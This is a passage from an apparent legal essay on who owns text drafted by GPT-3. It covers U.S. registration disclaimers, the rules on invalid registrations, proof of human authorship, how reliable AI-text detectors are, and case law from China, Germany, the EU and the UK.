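| How the 100-word text came about | Finished words written by the person | Person's share of all words supplied | What the person might own |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word changed in each of ten sentences | 10% | 9% (10 of 110) | The changes, if they are original together |
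| A 300-word outline, then 100 accepted words | 0% | 75% (300 of 400) | The outline, and any detailed plot that is still recognisable in the prose |
| 1,000 words cut to 100 | 0% | 0% | The selection, if it is original |

Neither percentage determines the last column. The person who made the cuts scores zero on both measures but may still have a thin copyright, while the person with 10 per cent may have nothing if the ten changes are synonyms. The outline would score 75 per cent whether it was a detailed story or a list of commonplace headings.

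Small changes would be hard to measure even if everyone accepted the same method. If an editor inserts "not" into the sentence "The minister knew about the payments", the new sentence contradicts the old one. The editor has added only about a seventh of the words but nearly everything that matters to the meaning. Copyright would not protect that contribution, since a single "not" is too short and commonplace.

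Percentages work better when people agree in advance on what to count and what the number is for. Pushkin could ask Marche for a book that was 95 per cent computer-generated because it was setting the terms of an experiment. Martin agreed to give 15 per cent of his writing income to a director and producer who had discussed his screenplay with him, because he worried that they would claim part of the authorship. A publisher could pay an editor according to the share of words they rewrote, and the two could use a log like CoAuthor's to settle any argument about the sum. Their contract would bind only them, so it would not stop a stranger from copying the sentences that no human wrote.

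## Who must prove which words a human wrote?

A website that copies part of an edited article can defend itself by arguing that a language model wrote the copied part. Under *Feist*, an owner who sues in the United States has to prove that the copied words were protected, but an early registration can shift much of that burden to the copier. How much of the burden shifts depends on what the owner told the Copyright Office about the machine draft, and the Office rarely checks these statements.

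### What an applicant must disclose

In its 2023 guidance, the U.S. Copyright Office told applicants to disclose AI-generated content in a work and explain briefly what a human contributed. They must also disclaim the AI content if it is "more than de minimis", meaning more than trivial. In other documents the Office calls this an "appreciable" amount, but it has not defined either term as a number of words or a percentage. One GPT-3 sentence in a long novel is presumably trivial, and four GPT-3 paragraphs in a short article are not.

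The rule applies to what ends up in the text. Jane Friedman reports that, in the Authors Guild's view, writers who use AI only for research, outlines or brainstorming don't have to disclose or disclaim anything.

Disclaimers are much older than language models. The U.S. Copyright Office pointed out in its brief against Jason Allen, who refused to add a disclaimer, that forms in use as early as 1909 had a space for the "New Matter in This Version". Someone who registers a translation today must exclude the original. The Office bases the disclaimer requirement on section 409(10) of the Copyright Act, which lets the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, ask for any information she considers relevant to whether a copyright exists and who owns it.

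### Filling in the form

The person with the bee article wrote 350 of its 750 words and kept four GPT-3 paragraphs after correcting their grammar. They would use the Office's Standard Application and might complete it like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Author | The user's own name |
| Author Created | Text of the opening and two further paragraphs; selection and arrangement of human-written and AI-generated text |
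| Material Excluded (Other) | Four paragraphs of text generated by artificial intelligence |
| New Material Added (Other) | The same contributions as under "Author Created" |
| Note to CO (optional) | GPT-3 produced ten paragraphs. The author deleted four, rewrote two and corrected the grammar in four |

GPT-3 and OpenAI are not listed as authors, because the Office tells applicants not to list an AI tool or its maker simply because they used the tool. If the user put the paragraphs in an obvious order, they should not claim the selection and arrangement. But they should claim everything else that is original, which Elisa Shupe apparently failed to do with her line edits.

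The form suits line editing less well. The Office supplies model wording for an arrangement of human and AI material, but not for a text with small changes in every sentence. An applicant could claim "revisions to text generated by artificial intelligence" and exclude the underlying draft. That description would be accurate, and the Office accepts descriptions this short, but it would not identify which words the editor wrote.

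Applicants who are unsure can state that the work contains AI-generated material, and the Copyright Office will contact them. Those who registered a text without mentioning AI should file a supplementary registration, which corrects the public record and produces a new certificate with a disclaimer.

### What the certificate proves

The presumption of validity that comes with an early certificate also covers the facts stated on it, which the U.S. Copyright Office says include who created the material.

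Suppose the user registers the bee article promptly, claims all 750 words and does not mention GPT-3. A website then copies one of GPT-3's paragraphs. The court will presume that the user wrote that paragraph, and the website has to produce evidence that they did not. It probably has none when the case begins, because GPT-3's draft is on the user's computer.

If the user has disclaimed the four GPT-3 paragraphs, no presumption covers them. The user must also show that what the website took came from the human part of the article. This is easy for the story about being stung at a wedding and much harder for scattered line edits.

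An owner who registers more than five years after publication can still sue, but the judge decides how much weight the certificate deserves.

### When the application is wrong

Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a mistake on the form invalidates a registration only if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate. The mistake must also be one that "would have caused" the Register of Copyrights to refuse the registration if she had known about it.

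The leading case on the first condition is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L.P.* (2022). Unicolors, which owned copyrights in fabric designs, had won a jury verdict against the clothing retailer H&M. H&M then attacked the registration because a single application could cover only designs published together. Unicolors had put 31 designs in one application, although it had at first reserved some of them for particular customers. It knew these facts but said it had not known that they broke the rule.

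Six of the nine justices held that ignorance of the law excuses a mistake here just as ignorance of the facts does. Justice Breyer compared Unicolors to a man who sees a scarlet tanager and calls it a cardinal. The man may have missed the bird's black wings, or seen them without knowing that cardinals don't have them, but either way he doesn't know his statement is wrong. Breyer also cited *Urantia*, in which the Ninth Circuit had said that courts overwhelmingly excused inadvertent mistakes on certificates.

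A novelist who sincerely believes that editing a GPT-3 draft makes every sentence their own has made a legal mistake, and might keep a registration that should have disclaimed the GPT-3 text. But courts do not have to accept that the belief was sincere. Breyer said that they may treat wilful blindness as knowledge, and may consider how serious the error was, how complex the rule is and how much experience the applicant has with copyright. A publisher that regularly registers books and employs lawyers could hardly claim not to know about guidance the Copyright Office issued in 2023.

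On the second condition, the court has to ask the Register what she would have done. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* lists 44 replies to such requests between July 2009 and April 2026, so these requests are fairly rare.

One of the latest replies raised a similar problem in a case that did not involve AI. Cynthia Foss, a graphic designer, had registered a 20-page brochure for a company that builds sunrooms. On the form she excluded some photographs and artwork, but she then told the Office by email that she was "the exclusive author and claimant to this graphic work", and the Office believed her. When she sued the company, it responded that it had supplied the text and photographs and that she had based the brochure on an earlier one. The Register advised in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights to Request* (2026) that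 the Office would not have registered Foss's claim to the artwork if it had known this. It would have asked her what she had contributed, and would have refused the claim if she had contributed only the general layout.

This leaves some doubt about an editor who hid a machine draft but made original changes to it. The Office would have refused a claim to the whole text, as it refused Allen's claim to his whole picture. The editor could reply that, if asked, they would have added a disclaimer and received a narrower certificate. The Register's reply in Foss's case suggests that she would consider the claim the applicant actually made, which would count against the editor, but the judge makes the final decision.

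An editor who loses the registration keeps the copyright in their own words and can apply again with a proper disclaimer. But they normally cannot get statutory damages or lawyers' fees, which often make a lawsuit affordable, for infringement that began before the new registration. Chauvet and Mottahed (2025) point out in *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* that lying on the application is also a crime, although the maximum fine is only $2,500.

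### Song lyrics in Frankfurt

Germany has no comparable registration system, so its courts face the problem of proof more directly. On 17 December 2025, the Regional Court in Frankfurt am Main decided a case (2-06 O 401/25) in which the defendant claimed that AI had written a song's lyrics.

The claimant, a songwriter, said she had written the lyrics herself in April 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated song lyrics*, a producer then used the music generator Suno to turn them into a song. She made small changes to the words in the process, and Suno probably made some too. Another artist asked for the rights to the lyrics and did not get them, but used much of the text in her own song. The Decoder's *German court says "It's AI" isn't enough to void copyright* reported in March 2026 that she promoted it on Instagram by urging people to listen before it "gets banned".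 The songwriter asked for a preliminary injunction against the company that distributed the song.

The distributor submitted an opinion from a music expert, who pointed to breaks in the lyrics' logic, formulaic sentences and a lack of poetic quality as signs of AI. The court's treatment of this evidence, which Hogan Lovells' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated song lyrics (Regional Court Frankfurt)* summarises, moves the burden back and forth:

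1. The claimant has to show that the lyrics qualify for copyright. She starts with an advantage, because section 10(1) of the German Copyright Act presumes that the person named as a work's author is its author.
2. The defendant can challenge this with specific, concrete indications that AI produced the text. The expert's opinion was specific enough.
3. The claimant must then explain in detail why those indications are misleading and how she wrote the text. If she used AI, she must identify the elements that came from her own creativity.
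4. The court weighs her account against the indications. In proceedings for a preliminary injunction, she can support it with an affidavit, which is a sworn written statement.

The songwriter submitted an affidavit and won. The court accepted that inconsistencies in the lyrics were strong signs of AI, but said they could also be an expression of artistic freedom. It added, though the decision did not depend on it, that there would have been a strong case against copyright if she had generated the lyrics with AI. Suno's changes made no difference because her own text was still recognisable.

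The expert opinion did not change the result, and The Decoder wrote that it "didn't move the needle". But the songwriter did have to explain herself because of it, which an unsupported accusation would not have required. Someone who could not describe how they wrote a text might have lost at that point.

The ruling is not a strong precedent, because the court decided quickly on written statements and a full trial might have required more evidence than the claimant's own word. An appeal was pending before the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt in June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright* (2026).

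The third step is the difficult one for the editor of a GPT-3 draft. The songwriter could deny using AI for the words, which is simpler than explaining who wrote which sentence. The Guardian could not have denied using AI, because it published its column under GPT-3's name. A writer who followed OpenAI's policy and stated in a foreword that GPT-3 had drafted part of the book would also have given anyone who copied the book the concrete indication they needed.

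### Drafts, logs and sworn statements

The best evidence is GPT-3's original output next to the finished text, because it lets a court see every change. The comparison can also weaken the case of the person who kept the output, for example by proving that GPT-3 wrote a paragraph to which a human added only two commas.

A word processor's version history, which records earlier states of a document, can show when text appeared. Four hundred words that appear in one second were pasted, while a paragraph that changes over three days suggests that someone was working on it. But a person can type out a chatbot's answer by hand, and the history will look like ordinary writing. A court can partly fill this gap by searching the chat log for the disputed sentences. The chatbot provider's own copy of the log, if one exists, is more trustworthy than a copy the author supplies.

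The AI's replies are more useful than the prompts for proving which words a human wrote. Lilian Doan Davis of the law firm Polsinelli, quoted in Currier (2026), advises companies to keep drafts, edits and records of who revised the AI output. She warns that prompt logs may show the process but do not replace evidence of human expression.

Many authors will have no records of which words they wrote. Jane Friedman quotes the Authors Guild's warning that an author may not remember which sentences were AI-generated, or may have died without keeping notes. Heirs could then be arguing, decades later, about a draft that nobody alive has seen.

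A sworn statement costs little and is sometimes the only evidence available, but it helps only if the judge believes the person who benefits from it. It works best for a simple claim, such as "I wrote these lyrics", because few people could honestly swear to the origin of each sentence in a novel they edited two years earlier.

Experts on style have no stake in the copyright, but they can only infer how someone wrote a text from how it reads. The flaws that the Frankfurt expert found in the lyrics also occur in songs written by humans. An expert who compared the text with the author's earlier work might do better, at least if the author had a distinctive style and wrote the earlier work without AI.

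### Can software detect the machine's sentences?

AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a text came from a language model, perform well when the text is entirely human-written or entirely machine-written. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), three detection methods distinguished the two with 92.8 to 98.7 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy was 65.8 to 93.2 per cent when they had to distinguish AI-written text from human text that AI had edited.

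*LLMTrace* (2025) tested AI-text detectors on several kinds of mixed text. They were accurate when a model had continued a human text or filled a gap in it, but much less accurate when a person had manually edited a model's text.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) collects results from earlier studies. In a 2025 study of about 6,500 texts, expert editing made machine text harder to detect. In another 2025 study, human and machine authorship alternated at the level of single words, and one common family of detectors had an average F1 score of 0.462. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector that caught 46 per cent of what it was looking for and was right about 46 per cent of the items it flagged would score 0.46.

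A 2024 study in the same collection used the 1,445 CoAuthor texts, which people had written with GPT-3. The researchers combined tools that divide a text into sections with tools that label each section as human or machine. The best combination reached a kappa of about 0.52, where 0 means agreement with the log no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The task was difficult partly because the average stretch by a single author was three sentences or shorter in almost half the texts. A court would have the same difficulty with a closely edited draft.

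Most detectors do not try to identify which words a human wrote. *MixDetect* (2026), which proposes a way to locate AI edits word by word, notes that earlier tools give one label or score for a whole text. A score for the whole bee article would not help a judge decide who wrote the one paragraph that a website copied.

Detectors also flag people's own writing as AI-generated. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64 per cent as AI-generated and GPTZero 38 per cent. But the detectors caught fewer than 4 per cent of AI-written abstracts after software designed to disguise machine text had reworked them.

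Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that GPT-3 wrote a paragraph or that the owner wrote it and had AI polish it. If a detector flags every paragraph by GPT-3 and 64 per cent of the polished human ones, a flag raises the probability that GPT-3 wrote the paragraph only from 50 to 61 per cent (1 ÷ 1.64). The 64 per cent comes from research abstracts, and the figure for essays or fiction could be quite different.

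The result also depends on which detector is used. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. The same edits raised the AI score on some detectors and lowered it on others, and rates of false accusation differed widely between detectors. Opposing parties in a lawsuit could therefore each find a detector that supported their case.

More fundamentally, an editor can help a machine text evade a detector without adding anything original. For *Triospect* (2026), five annotators disguised 250 machine texts by swapping synonyms, altering sentence structure and rearranging the flow of sentences. They changed more than half of each text but had to preserve its meaning. Many of these edits are mechanical changes that copyright usually doesn't protect. Conversely, an editor might add one original paragraph to a long machine draft and own that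 paragraph, even though the text as a whole still gets a high AI score.

Detector results might help a defendant explain why a court should ask for the author's drafts, but they are not a sound basis for deciding who wrote a particular sentence.

### The incentive to conceal

An applicant who hides a machine draft can get a certificate covering every word, while one who discloses it gets a certificate with a disclaimer. Stephen Thaler's lawyer had complained about the same problem. Even without a lawsuit, the holder of a false certificate can show it to a publisher or use it to threaten a copier who cannot afford to investigate.

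The U.S. Copyright Office answers that an accurate disclaimer also benefits the owner, because it takes only a few words, simplifies disputes and reduces the risk that an opponent will attack the registration. This is convincing for someone who has rewritten most of a draft, since the certificate will still cover nearly everything of value. It is much less convincing for someone who has only corrected a few commas. An honest application would leave them with nothing to register, so they are the most tempted to lie.

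The U.S. Copyright Office has limited means of catching applicants who don't disclose AI material. It receives about half a million applications a year and does not generally investigate the facts. Chauvet and Mottahed explain that it accepts applicants' statements unless they are implausible or conflict with its own records or public knowledge. Some applicants have revealed their use of AI by naming an AI tool in the work's title or acknowledgements, even though they disclosed no AI material in the application.

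The Copyright Office learned about the use of AI in the two best-known cases through publicity: press coverage in Allen's case and social media posts in Kris Kashtanova's. An unknown author who publishes a GPT-3 novel attracts no such attention, and the Office has no reliable way to detect AI-generated text.

A defendant in a lawsuit has a stronger motive to investigate and better tools. American procedure lets the parties demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath before trial. The sunroom company challenged Foss's registration using testimony she gave in January 2025, more than six years after she applied. The lawyers for someone accused of copying could similarly request an author's chat logs and ask whether the author used a model at all.

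Bill Rosenblatt, a publishing consultant quoted by Jane Friedman, says defence lawyers already look for technical faults in copyright registrations. He expects them to look routinely for AI-generated material too, perhaps down to the use of a single AI feature in Photoshop. If he is right, hiding a machine draft will become riskier for authors who sue, and authors who used no AI will find it more expensive to prove that they wrote their own books.

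## How do other countries treat machine-drafted text?

Chinese courts have upheld copyright in a stock-market article that software wrote in two minutes and in a picture that a user made by typing prompts. British legislation can give someone copyright in a text that has no human author. European Union law is closer to American law, although it tests originality differently.

### A law firm's report on film lawsuits

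China's Copyright Law protects original "intellectual achievements" in literature, art and science. The author is normally the natural person who created the work. A company or other organisation counts as the author if it directed the creation of a work that represents its will and for which it takes responsibility.

In September 2018 the Beijing Film Law Firm (Feilin in Chinese) published a statistical report on film lawsuits in Beijing. A day later, a copy without the firm's name appeared on a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu. The firm sued Baidu, which argued that the report was not the firm's work because the firm had generated it by clicking the "Visualization" button in a Wolters Kluwer legal database.

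The law firm won *Feilin v. Baidu*, although the case has a reputation as the one in which a Chinese court refused to protect AI writing. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *Civil Judgment* of 25 April 2019, the judges tested Baidu's defence by having the firm's lawyer log into the database in front of both sides. The lawyer generated one report on film cases in Beijing courts from 1995 to 2017 and another limited to copyright disputes. The judges then compared both with the published article. The only overlap in the text was a sentence about which district courts had heard the most film cases, and it was worded differently. The judges concluded that the firm had written the text itself, and protected it.

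The human work that counted was therefore the writing. The firm said it had read the search results, thrown out irrelevant cases and analysed the remaining 2,589. It also submitted an outline and drafts, which the judges on the whole accepted as evidence, although the firm had saved some of them only after publication. The judges denied it copyright in its 15 graphs because anyone who put the same data into the same software would get the same graphs, and the firm had no proof that it had improved the lines and colours by hand.

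The case is famous for a remark about the two reports from the courtroom test. The judges thought that these reports showed some originality, but held that they were not works because no natural person had created them. Wolters Kluwer had entered no keywords, and the user had entered only keywords. The firm's article was not such a report, so the remark did not decide the case. The court's own summary, in the Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*, leaves out the finding that the firm wrote its own text, which may help explain the misunderstanding. It records that the firm appealed and lost. The firm asked for 10,000 yuan and received 1,000, plus 560 for expenses.

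The judges added that a machine-generated report is not free for everyone to use. The software's user should have some "rights and interests" in the report, because the user paid for the software, chose the search and has a reason to circulate the result, while the developer can already earn money by charging for the software. *Copyrightability of AI-generated Content* (Yan, 2021), a set of training slides from the same court, also gives the argument for the developer, which is that the developer designed the program and its output while the user merely typed some keywords.

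Under the ruling, the user may indicate an interest in the report but may not sign it as its author, and the software's logo should appear on it. The judges did not say how long this interest lasts or exactly what it allows the user to prevent, so it is hard to tell how much it would be worth to someone who publishes an unedited GPT-3 article.

### Tencent's two-minute article

The Chinese technology company Tencent developed Dreamwriter, a program that writes news. On 20 August 2018 it produced a short report on the Shanghai stock index and published it within two minutes of receiving the market data. The report ended with a statement that "Tencent Robot Dreamwriter" had written it automatically. Another company, Yingxun, copied the whole report onto its own website, including that statement.

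Tencent sued in Shenzhen and won in late 2019. According to China Justice Observer's *Chinese Court Backs Copyrights for AI-Created Works* (2020), the judges accepted that nobody took part during the two minutes when the software was only applying its rules and templates. But they thought it wrong to treat those two minutes as the whole creative process, because people had started the software and decided how it would run.

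The judges instead counted the team's earlier choices. According to a case summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the team had decided what data to put in and in what format, set the conditions that would trigger an article, chosen the templates and the body of sample text, and trained the program that proofread the result. The judges held that it did not matter that Tencent's team made these choices beforehand rather than while writing, as an ordinary writer does. The award was 1,500 yuan, or about $216, according to China Daily.

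### Can the two rulings be reconciled?

Ju Yoen Lee (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Cases in China*, argued that the cases were quite similar because both courts protected a text that people had produced with a machine's help and treated an organisation as its author. Lee's description of the outcomes is correct.

The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Wolters Kluwer's staff must also have chosen templates and rules for the database's reports, but the Beijing judges gave them no credit for it, while the Shenzhen judges credited Tencent's team for very similar work. If the Shenzhen judges had heard the Beijing case, they might have found a human author behind the two reports from the courtroom test.

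The best available distinction between the two rulings is that Tencent's team set up Dreamwriter to write a particular kind of article for Tencent's own website and then ran it, while Wolters Kluwer built a tool for customers whose searches it could not foresee. The Beijing judges stressed that the developer had not run searches for its own needs. On this view, design choices count towards authorship if the people who make them also decide what the software will write about. Neither court put it in those terms, though, and the Shenzhen judges may simply have been more willing to recognise authorship.

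OpenAI is in a similar position to Wolters Kluwer, because it built GPT-3 without knowing what anyone would ask for. A person who types a one-line prompt has done little more than the lawyer who typed "film". A newspaper that gave GPT-3 a fixed structure, sample articles and its own data every morning would be more like Tencent. But Dreamwriter worked from templates that its team had selected, while most of the newspaper's wording would still come from GPT-3.

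For someone who edits a machine draft, the Beijing judges' method is more useful than either court's theory. They looked for differences between the software's text and the published text. If a court compared the Guardian's GPT-3 column with its eight drafts, the Guardian would presumably have a weaker case than the law firm, because many of the column's sentences would appear in the drafts.

### A picture made with prompts

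The Beijing Internet Court, which had decided the *Feilin* case, went much further in *Li v. Liu* (2023). In February that year Li used Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, to make a realistic picture of a young woman at dusk, and posted it online labelled "AI illustration". Liu used the picture to illustrate a poem, without Li's watermark. On 27 November the court held that the picture was a work, that Li was its author and that Liu had infringed the copyright. It ordered Liu to apologise publicly and pay 500 yuan, a tenth of what Li had asked for.

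Li gave the court a video that repeated the process step by step. Li chose two specialised models and typed a list of things the picture should contain, such as "golden hour" and "film grain", and a much longer list of things it should not. Li then set the image height, the number of processing steps and the random seed, the number that fixes the starting point of the generation. After seeing the first result, Li changed the influence of one model, then the seed, and then added words such as "shy" and "cool pose". Liu copied the fourth picture.

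The judges admitted that Stable Diffusion had drawn nearly all the lines and colours. They found Li's personal expression in the prompts used to design the figure, the settings used to arrange the layout, and the repeated adjustments. They said that a user's claim is stronger when the instructions are more specific and differ more from other people's. The test is sensible, but they applied it generously. Li had copied almost all of the longer list from an online forum, and much of the shorter one consists of stock photographic terms.

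At the hearing, Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures. The judges took this as a sign that Li's picture was not a "mechanical" result that anybody would have reached. The U.S. Copyright Office drew the opposite conclusion when it repeated the same cat prompt and got two quite different cats. Together, the tests show that the user influences the picture but that other things do too. This is true of most image generators, so the judges and the Office disagree about how much influence an author needs.

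The judges also considered whether Li was like a client who commissions a painting. They agreed that the painter is normally the creator in that case, but said that an AI model, unlike a painter, has no will of its own. They therefore saw Li as a person using a tool, with no other candidate for authorship. Under the reasoning of American cases such as *S.O.S. v. Payday*, the absence of a rival author would not have helped Li. The Beijing judges did not rely on that absence alone, since they had already found that Li's choices were expressive. They also argued, on policy grounds, that protecting such pictures would encourage people to create with the newest tools.

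This reasoning could also apply to text drafted by GPT-3. In Beijing, someone who wrote a distinctive, detailed prompt and revised it several times might own the resulting article without editing it. A user who asked once for an article about beekeeping would have a much weaker claim. Both would have to tell readers that they used AI, because the judges said that good faith and the public's right to know require a clear label, and they found Li's label sufficient.

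### Proof of the creative process

Li's video mattered because later claimants lost without comparable evidence. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case in Zhangjiagang about three pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. The court required clear documentation of how the user had made the pictures, including distinctive choices and modifications that altered the AI's first output. Refining prompts and adjusting settings could qualify. The claimant could not prove enough of this, so the court refused protection.

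The Beijing Internet Court also became stricter about evidence. SLW's *Beijing Internet Court requires evidence of creative effort* reports that a claimant, Zhou, had no records from when the picture was made and tried to re-create the process during the lawsuit. The court called this an "after-the-fact simulation" and rejected it.

Li also re-created the process afterwards, so the timing cannot be the whole explanation. Li used the original prompts, settings and seeds, and could show how each change led towards the disputed picture. Zhou used a software function that generates descriptive words for a picture. Those words described the finished image but were not evidence of what anyone had typed to make it.

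Few GPT-3 users could reproduce their output as Li did, by running the generator with a known seed. Someone who entered an old GPT-3 prompt again would usually get a different article, and OpenAI may have withdrawn the model. A Chinese author who wants to base a copyright claim on prompting therefore needs the original log. An editor also needs the machine draft to compare with the edited text, since a similar comparison helped the law firm in *Feilin*.

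### Are prompts themselves works?

A Shanghai court considered a case about the wording of prompts on 6 November 2025. The claimant had written six sets of prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which displayed them publicly beside the resulting pictures. The defendant copied the prompts and made similar pictures. McCarthy Tétrault's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026) quotes the judgment at length from a machine translation, so the quoted wording is less reliable than the general argument.

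Each prompt asked for a picture in the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha, named a creature or plant and usually a gemstone, and added phrases such as "Papyrus", "Biological notes" and "Mirror symmetry". The claimant compared the prompts to film scripts, which also guide other people's work and can be copyrighted.

The court rejected the claim on two grounds. The prompts were not original, because they listed conventional elements without grammatical or logical connection, and combining gemstones with animals was a common technique. They were also ideas, since they only told Midjourney what kind of painting the user wanted. The judges also worried that owning short combinations of words would restrict other people's use of language. They said that human input must be "creative, not merely laborious", which is close to the American rule in *Feist*.

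Richer prompts might qualify. The court contrasted a request to "write an article about snow", which is an idea, with a prompt containing a line of verse about thousands of pear trees blossoming overnight. The Tang dynasty poet Cen Shen wrote that line, so a user who typed it would not own it, but a user who wrote an equally original line might own theirs.

McCarthy Tétrault doubts that a literary work needs as much linguistic structure as the court demanded and points out that compilations often have none. An anthologist's list of poems, for example, has no grammar. The objection is fair, but the claimant would still have lost unless the selection of phrases was itself original.

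The Shanghai court did not decide whether the pictures were works, so it did not directly contradict *Li v. Liu*. There is still some tension between the rulings, because the Shanghai court treated a list of styles and visual elements as an idea that only particular lines and colours could express, while in Beijing a similar list helped to make Li the author of lines and colours that Stable Diffusion had drawn. A court that wanted to follow both rulings could rely on the fact that Li also adjusted the settings and compared several results. For unedited text, the Shanghai reasoning is less favourable to the user, because someone who asks for an article about snow has supplied none of its words.

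All of these rulings came from lower courts and may not settle the question. On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, including those over copyright, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026).

### Eleven words in the European Union

In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice extended the EU's test of originality, the "author's own intellectual creation", to all kinds of work. Infopaq, a Danish company, monitored newspapers for its customers. Its software scanned articles, searched for a keyword and saved it with the five words on either side, eleven in all. The Court held that single words on their own could not be protected but that an extract this short could be, and it left the Danish courts to decide whether particular extracts were.

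The Court later said in *Painer*, the case about a portrait photograph, that an intellectual creation requires authors to make "free and creative choices" and so give the work their "personal touch". In *Football Dataco* (2012), it held that labour and skill are not enough by themselves, and that choices dictated by technical needs or strict rules do not count.

The number eleven is easy to misunderstand. Suppose GPT-3 drafts an article about a closed bridge, and an editor adds one of these sentences:

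> The bridge will reopen to all traffic on Monday 4 May.

> The council blames the river, which has declined to comment publicly.

Each is eleven words long. The first states a fact in about the only way a newspaper would, so the editor has made no creative choice. The second is a joke that another editor would not have written, and a court could well find that it is the editor's own intellectual creation. Eleven synonyms scattered through the article would not form an eleven-word passage, and the editor would have to show that together they gave the text a personal character it had lacked.

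*Infopaq* therefore helps people who write short additions, but it does not help them to claim sentences whose words GPT-3 chose and ordered.

Kamocki, Bond and colleagues conclude in *Mind the Ownership Gap?* that autonomous AI output fails the European test of originality. They cite Advocate General Trstenjak's opinion in *Painer*, which advised the Court that only human creations can qualify. They note that the American standard is somewhat lower, so some AI text might have the necessary creative spark and fail in the United States only because no human wrote it. In the EU, lack of originality and lack of a human author are hard to separate, because a text that reflects nobody's free choices has no author and is not original.

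They distinguish AI-generated text from AI-assisted text, which has enough human involvement to qualify for copyright, and admit that drawing the line is extremely delicate. For example, they wrote their own article in a word processor with a spellchecker, and nobody would deny them copyright in it. But someone who only corrects the spelling in text written by GPT-3 gets no copyright.

Kamocki and colleagues suggest that courts may come to accept less human involvement over time, as they did with photography. Early judges emphasised the photographer's choice of lighting. Modern cameras can handle lighting automatically, yet digital photographs still have copyright. The comparison is only partly persuasive, because a photographer with an automatic camera still decides where to point it and when to press the button. A person who accepts a finished article has made no equivalent decision about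 its sentences.

Courts in EU countries have so far been cautious about granting copyright in AI output. In 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague refused to protect a picture made with the image generator DALL·E, holding that an AI system cannot be an author and that the claimant had not proved that his prompt produced the picture. The Frankfurt court's remark about AI-written song lyrics suggests a similar view.

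### Computer-generated works in the United Kingdom

Under section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Guadamuz applied this rule by analogy to the macaque's pictures. Copyright in a computer-generated work lasts fifty years from the end of the year in which the computer made it, instead of the usual seventy years after an author's death. The person treated as the author does not have the usual moral rights, such as the right to be named.

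The section does not specify whether that person is the user or the developer. The main case is *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), about the pictures an arcade pool game displayed during play. The High Court held that the programmer had made the necessary arrangements, because he had designed the elements on the screen and the rules for combining them, and the player had contributed nothing artistic.

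*Nova* supports OpenAI's claim over the prompter's less than it first appears to, because the game's programmer had settled what the balls, cue and table looked like, while OpenAI's engineers settled nothing about the Guardian's column. The Act also uses almost the same phrase to define the producer of a film, who is typically the person who organises and pays for the production. On that analogy, the better candidate is the user who decided to have an article written and set GPT-3 to work, or the user's employer. No British court has had to apply *Nova* to choose between these candidates for a language model's prose, so the question remains unsettled.

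The greater difficulty is that UK copyright protects literary works only if they are original. In 1988, British judges mainly asked whether the author had used enough independent skill and labour, a test that could be stretched to cover a computer's output. British courts later adopted the European test, which requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation, and the Court of Appeal confirmed this in *THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2023).

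This leaves section 9(3) with little effect. A user who made enough free and creative choices is an ordinary human author and does not need the section, while text made without those choices is not original, so the section cannot protect it. The usual reply is that Parliament must have meant the section to protect something. A court could follow that intention by asking whether the text would have been original if a human had written it, or only whether it was copied from elsewhere. Either approach would protect GPT-3's prose, but neither fits easily with the requirement that a work reflect its author's personality.

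The section could create two copyrights in an edited draft. The editor would have ordinary copyright in their original changes, and whoever made the arrangements would have the shorter copyright in GPT-3's sentences. The main practical advantage is that if the same person held both, a copier would gain little by arguing about who wrote which words.

Kamocki and colleagues see little evidence from the UK that a property right of this kind solves the problems of generative AI. The British government has had similar doubts. After one consultation, it decided in 2022 to leave the law unchanged, but in a second, opened in December 2024, it proposed to abolish the special protection unless respondents could show that it did some good. People who use AI as a tool and contribute their own creativity would keep ordinary copyright. Only Parliament can repeal the section, so a publisher who hopes to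 rely on it should first check that it is still in force.

### One lightly edited article in four legal systems

Suppose someone asks GPT-3 in one line for an article about a closed bridge. They correct the grammar, swap a dozen words for synonyms, cut one repeated sentence and add a joke about the river at the end. A rival website then copies the article.

| | GPT-3's sentences | The joke about the river |
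|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody owns them | Probably the editor's, although one sentence is a small basis for a lawsuit |
| China | Probably not a work after a one-line prompt, but under *Feilin* the user may have some lesser interest in them | The editor's, if it is original and there is evidence of who wrote it |
| European Union | Nobody owns them | The editor's, if a court sees free and creative choices in it |
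| United Kingdom | Possibly the user's for fifty years, if section 9(3) is in force and a court finds a way round the originality test | The editor's, on the same test as in the EU |

The grammar corrections and synonyms would probably add no copyright protection in any of the four jurisdictions. A website that deleted the joke and kept the rest would therefore be safe in the United States and most likely in the EU, but would run some risk in China and the UK.

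A change in how the user worked would affect the answer most in China. If the user had spent an afternoon developing an unusual and detailed prompt, compared several drafts and kept a record of every step, a judge who followed *Li v. Liu* might grant them copyright in the whole article. Given the same record, the U.S. Copyright Office would ask which sentences the user had written.

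## If no human wrote the words, who owns them, and should anyone?

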